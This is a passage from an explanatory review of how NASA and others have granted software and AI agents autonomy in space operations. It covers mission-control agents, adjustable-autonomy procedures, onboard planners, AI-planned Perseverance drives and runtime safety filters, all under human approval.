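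In one NASA demonstration, an Astrobee responded to a simulated build-up of carbon dioxide by searching the cabin. It recognised a printed image of a sock that researchers had placed over an air vent, and took the initiative in asking a person to do what it could not. Designers had imagined similar work for the Personal Satellite Assistant. Because the researchers had set up the blockage, the demonstration tested whether the parts worked together. A real blockage might be behind a panel, and the robot would have to recognise things that nobody had prepared it to find.

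Ground control is particularly valuable for a cabin robot because it takes almost none of the crew's time. A controller in California can inspect a rack with an Astrobee without an astronaut having to stop work. On the way to Mars, the same job would require either a robot that could do it without help or an astronaut with time to spare.

### When the ground can't answer quickly

NASA's Autonomous Mission Operations project changed the relationship between the crew and mission control, which the robot tests had left much as it was. Unlike the K10 test, it included a comparison. In 2012, crews in a mock deep-space habitat at Johnson Space Center worked with a flight control team on routine jobs, equipment failures and medical emergencies. The researchers delayed messages by a few seconds to simulate a lunar mission, 50 seconds for a nearby asteroid, or five minutes for Mars.

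The crews worked in two ways. In one, they and the controllers followed space station practices, with the ground team doing much of the monitoring and guiding the crew by voice. In the other, they had text messaging, better displays for procedures and warnings, and rules for communicating across a delay.

Workload generally rose with the delay for both controllers and crews. The new tools reduced workload and made coordination easier. When the delay increased from 50 seconds to five minutes, crew workload rose again with the station's usual practices but stayed level or fell with the new tools.

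In the framework's terms, the delay removed a possibility, since nobody could hold a normal conversation with the ground. The tools then gave the crew new capabilities. The crews received all the tools together, so the comparison shows their combined value but not whether the displays mattered more than the text messages. A mock habitat also cannot reproduce the danger of a real failure far from Earth. That danger might make people more careful or more anxious to hear from the ground.

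The project moved to the station in 2014, where astronauts used software to manage a water-quality analyser and some of the laptops. Controllers on the ground normally managed both, so the crew gained the authority to make decisions as well as new tools. These jobs suited a first attempt because a mistake with either would be inconvenient but not an emergency.

#### Letting crews plan their own day

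Early station crews were not supposed to change their timetables, although they sometimes did. NASA later let astronauts and analogue crews arrange parts of their own day with a program called Playbook. It shows activities on a timeline and warns the user when a change breaks a constraint, for example by scheduling two people to use the same equipment at once.

The main change is in what people, rather than a machine, are permitted to do. Astronauts were always able to swap two jobs, and now they are allowed to. The software also helps them plan within the limits on power, equipment and communications, which used to be the work of planners on the ground because few astronauts could remember every limit.

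In a NASA laboratory experiment with 15 novice schedulers, more constraints made planning slower, less accurate and more demanding. A crew might therefore do best if planners filled in part of the day and left the crew to arrange the flexible jobs. If four astronauts each spent half an hour a day on scheduling, they would use two hours of crew time a day. Letting them schedule their own work would be worthwhile only if it saved at least that much time or made them sufficiently happier.

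### An alarm on the way to Mars

Handling faults is harder to hand over than scheduling, because people may have to act before they know what has happened. On 14 January 2015, an alarm on the space station indicated that toxic ammonia might be leaking into the cabin. The crew shut themselves in the Russian part of the station. Controllers on the ground found none of the other expected signs of a leak and traced the alarm to a faulty data unit. Restarting the unit cleared the problem, and air tests found no ammonia.

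*Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher, 2026) proposes a system that would help a crew investigate such an alarm without support from the ground. An AI agent coordinates the work but does not decide how likely each explanation is or carry out any critical action. Separate programs rank the explanations, keep the record and check whether each request is allowed.

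In the Mars version of the ammonia alarm, safety software automatically shuts off ventilation, and the agent tells the crew to move to a safe area. It asks whether anyone noticed haze, irritation or strange noises. Nobody did, which makes a leak less likely but does not rule it out. The agent then sends a flying robot, already inside the sealed module, to take pictures and measure the air near the suspect equipment. The robot finds no ammonia, and diagnostic data suggest a faulty data unit. The crew approves a restart and stays out until an independent measurement shows the air is safe.

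In this design, the agent may start information-gathering actions from a fixed list, after a check. Actions that change the spacecraft or commit the crew to something require the crew's approval, except for safety responses that people have authorised in advance. When no crew is aboard, the agent may also take certain reversible actions by itself. Its permissions therefore change with the circumstances, much as they do under KAoS policies.

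The agent and the crew share the initiative: the agent can begin an investigation and ask a question that no crew member thought of, while the crew can accept, change, decline or postpone its suggestions. Daphne, an assistant for spacecraft faults that researchers at Texas A&M University tried with crews in NASA's HERA habitat in Houston, similarly suggests causes and procedures and leaves the decision to people, but the new proposal adds a robot that can go and inspect things.

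#### No reading is not a negative reading

Lopez-Francos and colleagues require the record to distinguish between evidence nobody has collected, a measurement that failed and a measurement that found nothing. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the leak is real, and the robot's sensor would detect nine out of ten real leaks. If it detects nothing, the chance of a leak falls to

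(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.024

or about 2 per cent. But if the robot gets stuck on the way and the software records its silence as "no ammonia", the estimate falls by just as much without any new evidence. Even a correct 2 per cent is too high for people to return without another test, which is why the crew in the scenario stays isolated.

#### One run in a laboratory

In the other scenario, a connector at a lunar base overheats and the power becomes unstable. The cause could be the power source, the equipment using it, the cable or the connector. A robot finds that the connector is loose and dirty, and the crew decides whether to isolate it, reroute the power or repair it. Lopez-Francos and colleagues did not build this version. Like the Mars scenario, this one illustrates how the design would work but provides no evidence of how well crews would perform with it.

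The researchers built a prototype for the ammonia alarm scenario. A small tabletop robot talked to the person playing the crew, and a wheeled robot stood in for a flying one. The wheeled robot drove by itself to a mock equipment rack and took a real picture, but the ammonia reading, the spacecraft data and the faulty unit were all simulated. The complete sequence worked in the run they describe. They say this shows integration, not better diagnosis, and that they still have to test missing, late and conflicting evidence.

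The most revealing test would give the crew conflicting evidence. In the demonstration, every new piece of information supported the same conclusion, so the agent's explanation was easy to accept. If the robot found no ammonia while a crew member's eyes were stinging, a clear explanation of the system's ranking might help the crew see why the robot could have missed the leak, or it might persuade them to trust the robot over their own symptoms.

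Lopez-Francos and colleagues suggest testing the system in CHAPEA, NASA's year-long simulation of life on Mars, where researchers could measure diagnosis, workload, trust and the quality of decisions. Because each crew has only four people, a fair test would have to give the same crew several comparable faults, some to handle with the agent and robot and others with ordinary displays and procedures. It should also include at least one real leak, because a crew that has seen only false alarms may come to expect another false alarm.

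## Autonomy in operating space missions

Software on an operating mission may run every day for years, and a mistake can lead to the loss of a spacecraft that nobody can replace. Missions are therefore good evidence of which permissions people will actually give a machine. It is harder to tell from them whether the machine did better than people would have, because no mission is flown again with people making the machine's decisions.

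Very little of the IHMC–NASA framework reached operations directly. The clearest example is a group of mission control agents that move files, which came from the Ames side of the collaboration and run on Brahms without IHMC's KAoS policies. The other systems described here developed separately, although their designers faced many of the same choices about permission and approval.

### Moving files for the space station

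The space station's crew and the ground exchange thousands of files a week, including schedules, procedures, photographs, emails and newspapers. In the 2000s, the OCA officer, named after the Orbital Communications Adapter, handled these transfers from a back room in Houston. After each transfer, the officer had to copy many of the same files to laptops on the ground that mirrored the ones in orbit. The computers were on three unconnected networks, so officers carried files between them on a USB stick.

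In *NASA's OCA Mirroring System*, Sierhuis, Clancey and colleagues describe how agents took over the copying. The researchers spent six months observing the officers and simulating their work in Brahms. With agents added, the simulation predicted that copying would fall from 6.7 per cent of an officer's shift to 0.4 per cent. Turning the simulated agents into working software took one month, but getting permission to connect the three networks took six.

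The system, called OCAMS, went into service in July 2008. An agent decides whether each file needs copying, and the officer can accept the decision, reverse it or choose to copy the file by hand. Officers can also do the whole job without the agents. The OCA team insisted on this, partly so that trainees would still learn to do it.

In about five months, OCAMS processed 128,311 files and copied 19,711 of them. About 14 per cent of the copied files had a problem that an officer had to handle, or roughly 17 a day. Sierhuis and colleagues conclude that OCAMS saved about 79 per cent of the time officers had spent on copying, less than the predicted 93 per cent.

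Nobody timed the officers, so the estimate assumes that the simulation was right and that sorting out a failed copy takes as long as copying a file by hand. If it took twice as long, the saving would be about 65 per cent. The file counts are more reliable, as is the finding that every officer on duty used the system.

Hall, Clancey and colleagues, in *ISS Operations Cost Reductions through Automation of Real-Time Planning Tasks*, describe how the agents' work grew:

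| Release | Date | What the agents took on | What people could control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | July 2008 | Copying files to the ground laptops | The decision on each file |
| 2.0 | March 2009 | Archiving and deleting files | The rules for handling files, through a prototype editor |
| 3.0 | September 2009 | Delivering files and notifying the people who had asked for them | Requests, through a system that controllers already used |
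| 4.0 | Summer 2011 | Sending files to the station and fetching them | Approval by the flight director and any other controllers required |

The first release ran on a separate computer, so controllers could isolate it if they suspected it of causing trouble. According to Hall and colleagues, this also reassured security staff and managers who were still sceptical about automation in mission control.

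The rule editor was OCAMS's closest equivalent to the policies in Bradshaw and colleagues' framework. It let officers change what the agents did without waiting for a programmer. By the fourth release, each procedure also specified who could request a transfer and who had to approve it. The agents could by then do nearly the whole job, but people still decided which transfers to allow.

NASA continued after the first release had removed the most annoying task because Sierhuis and colleagues expected no savings in operating costs until the agents could do all of the OCA officer's work. Saving 79 per cent of the copying time would free about 23 minutes of an eight-hour shift, which would help the officer, but NASA would still have to staff the post day and night. Freed argues in *Trusted Autonomy for Space Flight Systems* that partial automation in general can even cost more than none, and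 that the large savings may come only when a whole job or interface is eliminated. Hall and colleagues expected NASA to eliminate the OCA post in 2012 and give any remaining duties to other planners.

### Automating a procedure one step at a time

Spacecraft crews and controllers follow written procedures, which offer another way to introduce automation gradually. TRACLabs, a Houston company, developed procedures in which a person can hand over individual steps to automation. Its researchers had previously worked on the 3T control software for NASA's sealed habitat.

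Schreckenghost's *Human Interaction with Control Software Supporting Adjustable Autonomy* lists four reasons that people took manual control of the air system in the habitat test: novel or uncontrollable events, missing instruments, safety, and a preference for doing something another way. The software that monitored for problems kept running in manual mode, so people still received alarms after taking control.

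Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues, in *Adjustable Autonomy with NASA Procedures*, describe the later system. A person can set a whole procedure, a step or a single instruction to one of three modes:

- In *manual* mode, a person carries out the action, and the software keeps track of progress.
- In *consent* mode, the software asks for approval and then acts.
- In *automated* mode, the software acts as soon as the necessary conditions hold.

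The procedure's writer decides in advance which settings are allowed. The choice may be limited by a flight rule that requires human approval for a command, or by the lack of a sensor to show whether a valve has closed. Within those limits, an operator can change the settings until the procedure starts. Since the procedure already contains both the manual and the automatic method, NASA does not have to certify it again when a setting changes.

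Writing the automatic method showed how much the existing procedures left out. One step may come before another because the reverse order would be dangerous, or only because that order is easier to remember. Controllers learn the difference in training, but someone must write it down for software. The added conditions can also show operators what to check before acting.

The first evaluation used a detailed simulation of the space station's power system. After a switch tripped and cut off power to some equipment, the researchers ran the same 16-step procedure twice, first entirely by hand and then with eight steps automated. Both runs worked. The second seemed faster because nobody had to search through displays for each reading, but the researchers call the evidence for this anecdotal.

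The second evaluation involved Centaur, a humanoid robot that a supervisor commanded with a delay of 5 to 10 seconds. The researchers wrote 16 procedures for collecting samples and had evaluated five of them by publication. The software sent commands to the robot and prompted the supervisor to do tasks such as checking that the robot's base was ready or showing its vision system where to look.

These tests show that one procedure can serve both people and machines, but they don't show that mixed procedures reduce mistakes. The way the software handles consent also looks awkward. If an operator refuses consent for a step, the software stops the procedure and exits, so an operator who only wants to do that step by hand has to set it to manual beforehand.

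Schreckenghost and colleagues compare their method with Bradshaw and colleagues' policies, because both restrict what software may do and let people change the restrictions. But their method builds on earlier work with the space shuttle's robot arm, and the person always chooses the setting. Unlike the Carnegie Mellon assembly robots, their software cannot decide for itself to ask for help.

### A day in charge of Deep Space 1

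Remote Agent's designers originally wanted it to control Deep Space 1 for the whole mission. According to Freed, the project reduced this to partial control during two weeks when nothing critical was due to happen, and even that was unusually generous.

The experiment began on 17 May 1999. Remote Agent planned and carried out the spacecraft's activities, but the next morning controllers noticed that it had not switched off the ion engine when it should have. Two parts of the software were each waiting for the other, a fault called a *deadlock*. Controllers ended the run, found the cause and tried a shorter scenario on 21 May. Over the two runs, Remote Agent also handled simulated faults, including an electronics unit that needed restarting and a thruster that would not fire.

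It was in control without human supervision for a combined 24 hours, according to *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025). That is less than a sixth of the six and a half days NASA had planned before launch.

Engineers already knew this kind of fault was possible. Freed describes how, before the flight, they checked part of Remote Agent with *model checking*, which systematically explores the states a program can reach. They found five errors in how simultaneous tasks interacted that extensive ordinary testing had missed. The deadlock in flight was the same kind of error, in a part they had not checked this way. According to a later study, better tools would have made the checking easier and would very likely have caught the deadlock.

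The Remote Agent experiment showed that the planner worked, but it also exposed a weakness in the software around it. Remote Agent could choose sensible actions and still stop because of a coincidence of timing. The spacecraft survived because its controllers had chosen a quiet period for the experiment and could still take over, so the stalled program delayed them by a few days.

### Planning with people and without them

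On the Mars Exploration Rover mission, NASA kept the planning software on Earth. After Spirit and Opportunity landed in January 2004, controllers used MAPGEN (Mixed-Initiative Activity Plan Generator) to plan the rovers' daily activities. Scientists usually asked for more observations than time, energy and equipment allowed, and MAPGEN helped a controller choose and arrange them within those limits.

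The controller and MAPGEN edited the same plan. If the controller moved a photograph to the afternoon, MAPGEN could shift other activities to keep the plan within the rules. The controller could also lock some activities in place and have MAPGEN fit others around them. This meets Bradshaw and colleagues' conditions for mixed initiative far better than the Progress docking does, because both parties could place activities and exactly which ones each would place was not settled at the start.

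MAPGEN's developers had expected controllers to let it draft a complete plan and then adjust the result. Controllers were happy to let MAPGEN enforce the rules, but they preferred to add activities a few at a time because a whole plan was hard to understand when it arrived at once. The developers also found that people wanted to know why the program had left something out, which it did not explain well.

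People finished and checked the plan on Earth, so a poor suggestion from MAPGEN wasted planning time but did not endanger the rover. The program ran every day on a mission whose managers would probably not have accepted an onboard planner. It is harder to say how much science MAPGEN added, because the controllers of both rovers used it and there is no comparison without it.

NASA gave software more freedom on Earth Observing-1, a satellite launched in 2000 that had already completed its main mission. The Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, which Steve Chien led at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), began trials on board in 2003. Its programs examined new images for eruptions, floods, ice and clouds, and its planner could change the satellite's schedule in response. In May 2004, for example, the software detected heat from the Antarctic volcano Erebus and scheduled another observation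 for a few hours later. Waiting for people on the ground to examine the first image would have taken much longer.

The software took over routine science operations late in 2004 and stayed in use until the satellite retired in 2017. Its developers reported that it saved more than a million dollars a year in operating costs. Another program checked the planner's commands, and the satellite's original fault protection remained as a backup. The satellite's slow processor also limited how much replanning the software could do. For most of its decisions, a mistake would probably only waste a picture, so it was much easier to leave unsupervised than a program that fires an engine.

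### How Perseverance drives and plans

The Perseverance rover landed on Mars in February 2021 with a navigation system called AutoNav. People send the rover a series of waypoints, and AutoNav uses its cameras to steer around obstacles between them. Vandi Verma and colleagues at JPL reported in 2023 that AutoNav had evaluated the route for 88 per cent of the 17.7 kilometres the rover drove in its first Martian year. In 14 years, the Opportunity rover had driven only 2.4 kilometres using an earlier form of self-driving.

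By 11 October 2026, Perseverance had driven more than 45 kilometres and passed Opportunity's distance record, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026). The record shows that controllers now routinely use self-driving, although distance alone does not measure autonomy, since the rovers had different wheels, goals and terrain.

People were slower to let the rover adjust its own schedule. Its onboard planner arrived in a software update in late 2023, more than two and a half years after landing. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) write in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* that the planner makes scheduling decisions on the spot to reduce wasted time and energy.

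Fixed schedules waste time because no one knows exactly how long each activity will take. If a drive could take between one and two hours, the schedule has to reserve two, and a rover that arrives after 70 minutes sits idle for the other 50. An onboard planner can start the next observation early or let the rover sleep to save power. People still choose the observations, but they no longer have to predict exactly when each one will start.

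Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that the planner has raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10 per cent. This is a substantial gain for a mission with a limited life, and it required giving the planner only a fairly small amount of autonomy. At 10 per cent, ten days with the planner would produce as much science as 11 days without it.

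#### Two drives with a route from an AI model

People still chose the waypoints. In December 2025, JPL tried having Claude, a model made by Anthropic, choose them instead. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later.

Claude ran on Earth, where it used orbital images and terrain slope data to identify hazards, such as boulders and sand ripples, and plan a route. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. JPL engineers had first given it data and lessons from years of driving.

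The engineers then ran the commands through a simulation of the rover that checked more than 500,000 variables. They also reviewed the route and made small changes. At one narrow corridor, ground-level pictures gave them a clearer view of the sand ripples on each side, so they divided the route more finely than Claude had.

JPL describes the route as created "without the input of human route planners", which is true of the first draft but not of the plan that went to Mars. JPL also says the model used the same images and data as human planners, but Anthropic says it had not seen the ground-level pictures. The drivers' review was probably useful because they had these pictures, since another look at the view from orbit might have missed the ripples as well.

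The engineers could change the route or decide not to send it before the commands left Earth, but afterwards nobody could have stopped the rover in time to avoid an obstacle. The second drive took two and a half hours, averaging about 1.6 metres a minute. A signal took about 20 minutes each way, so even with constant radio contact, the rover would have travelled about 65 metres between meeting a problem and receiving an order to stop. During the drive, safety depended on the rover's own ability to detect hazards and choose a path between waypoints. Neither account names the person with final authority to approve or cancel the drive.

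In the drives, a model on Earth did work that the rover's drivers had previously done, subject to their approval. Perseverance followed waypoints as usual and gained no new freedom. JPL could have given the model far more self-directedness by letting it send commands unreviewed, without any improvement in its ability to read a map.

Anthropic reports that JPL's engineers expect this method to halve the time spent planning routes. The estimate was made after two drives and comes from a company with an interest in the result. A useful trial would time the whole job, including data preparation and review, on many routes with and without the model. It would also count the serious mistakes that reviewers caught and, if possible, those they missed.

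### Supervising a spacecraft that has learned to fly

The US Air Force Research Laboratory's STARS programme, which Hobbs and colleagues describe, goes further by letting a neural network control a spacecraft's movements. The network learns by trial and error in a simulation that rewards good results, a method called *reinforcement learning*. One of its tasks is to fly around another satellite and inspect it.

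An operator chooses a network before the mission, such as one that saves fuel or one that finishes sooner. The operator also sets safety limits, ranks them by priority and can turn some off. If the network behaves unacceptably, the operator can override it with prepared commands. The team had hoped to let operators change the balance between goals during a mission, but left this out because it was not yet mature enough.

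Between the network and the thrusters is a program called *run time assurance*, which checks every action against the limits. It can work in two ways. A switching filter replaces an unsafe controller with a simpler one that engineers have verified. An optimising filter makes the smallest change that keeps the spacecraft safe:

actual action = the safe action closest to the desired action

Suppose an inspecting craft may approach at no more than 1 centimetre a second for every 10 metres of distance. At 50 metres, the limit is 5 centimetres a second. If the network commands 8 centimetres a second, an optimising filter slows the craft to 5 and lets the inspection continue. A switching filter might instead hand over to a controller that takes the craft to a safe parking orbit. The optimising filter keeps more of the mission going, but the switching filter is easier to reason about.

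Like a KAoS Guard, run time assurance enforces limits from outside the agent, but it runs inside a fast control loop and can change an action as well as allow or block it.

Hobbs and colleagues found that networks trained with a filter came to rely on it in risky situations unless the training penalised them each time it intervened. This matters because an operator may be able to turn off a limit that the network relies on. A network trained with the penalty is more likely to stay safe without the filter.

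The STARS researchers tested their methods in simulation and in the laboratory, including with drones that moved like satellites. The interface was a prototype, and they left studies of operators for later, so there is no evidence yet that someone supervising several spacecraft would understand why the filter had intervened or would choose sensible limits under pressure.

### Why operators withhold permission

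Freed observed that mission managers usually regarded intelligent control as an unacceptable risk and left it off their spacecraft. Such software is hard to verify because a planner can respond to far more situations than anyone can test, and its decisions are often hard to inspect. Much of the software also began as research or was written for a single mission, so managers had no record of how it behaved elsewhere.

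Automation is easier to test and back up on aircraft than on spacecraft. Manufacturers can make many test flights, and if a fault appears later, trained pilots are usually there to take over or land. A spacecraft may never be tested in its operating environment before the mission. Its software also depends on a correct description of the hardware, so a planner that works correctly can still overheat an instrument if an engineer gave it the wrong temperature limit.

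#### The arithmetic of rare failures

An invented example shows how hard it is to establish that a useful planner is safe enough. Suppose a rover has 1,000 working days left, and a planner adds a tenth of a day's science each day. If a planning error destroyed the rover, it would cost about 1,000 days of science. The planner is worth using only if the extra risk of losing the rover is below

0.1 / 1,000 = 1 in 10,000 per day

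If a system runs through a test without failing, the highest daily failure rate reasonably consistent with that result is about three divided by the number of days tested. Showing that the daily risk is below 1 in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a failure. Simulations can run much faster, but they contain only the problems that people put into them.

The calculation also suggests that limiting the harm from planning errors is a better approach than endless testing. If other software reliably puts the rover into a safe mode after a planning error, and recovery takes ten days, the planner breaks even if it makes one such error every 100 days. About 300 days without such an error would be enough to rule out a higher rate. Such protection makes Earth Observing-1 and Perseverance's planner easier to accept, as long as it works and does not share the planner's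 mistakes.

Manoeuvres near another spacecraft leave less room for recovery. Hobbs and colleagues cite NASA's 2005 DART mission (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology), in which a series of faults led a spacecraft to collide with the satellite it was supposed to approach. Two years later, the Orbital Express experiment approached, captured and refuelled a satellite. Two missions are too few to estimate a general failure rate, but they show why a manager would want a separate limit on approach speed.

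#### Who answers for a mistake

Managers also have reason to be cautious because they are held responsible for failures, so a cautious choice can be sensible for them even when it is a poor one for the mission. If a manager refuses a planner that would have returned 10 per cent more science, few people will notice the missing observations, but if the manager permits it and the spacecraft is lost, there will be an investigation.

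Approval by a person, such as the flight director in OCAMS or the JPL drivers who approved Claude's route, makes responsibility clearer. But a person who approves hundreds of plans without the time or information to judge them takes the blame for the software's mistakes without preventing many of them. The JPL drivers were better placed to judge the sand ripples, because they had pictures that the model lacked and time to look at them.

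#### Trust after long use

Freed thinks that perhaps the best source of trust in complex software is a long record of use, preferably on several missions. But managers want to see this record before they allow the software to be used. One solution is to first use the software when there is less to lose. Opportunity had been on Mars for about six years when it first used AEGIS, a program that selects targets for observation according to scientists' instructions. Curiosity and Perseverance used AEGIS later, when it already had a record on Opportunity.

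Automation is safer to introduce in mission control than on a spacecraft, but it can still cause problems there. Hall and colleagues describe a program that let people in different organisations prepare their own messages for the station's crew, a job that had needed a dedicated controller. Soon after its release, the crew and controllers noticed that messages were formatted inconsistently and a few documents had lost part of their content. The cause was a commercial product that imitated Microsoft Word. The team went back to preparing messages the old way and released a replacement about six months after the first version.

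People could go back to doing the work themselves because they still knew how. NASA removed a full-time console post in 2010 as a result of its automation projects, and if a similar fault appeared years later, there might be nobody on shift who had done the work recently. The OCA team's demand that trainees learn to copy files by hand preserves a skill they would need if the agents stopped working.
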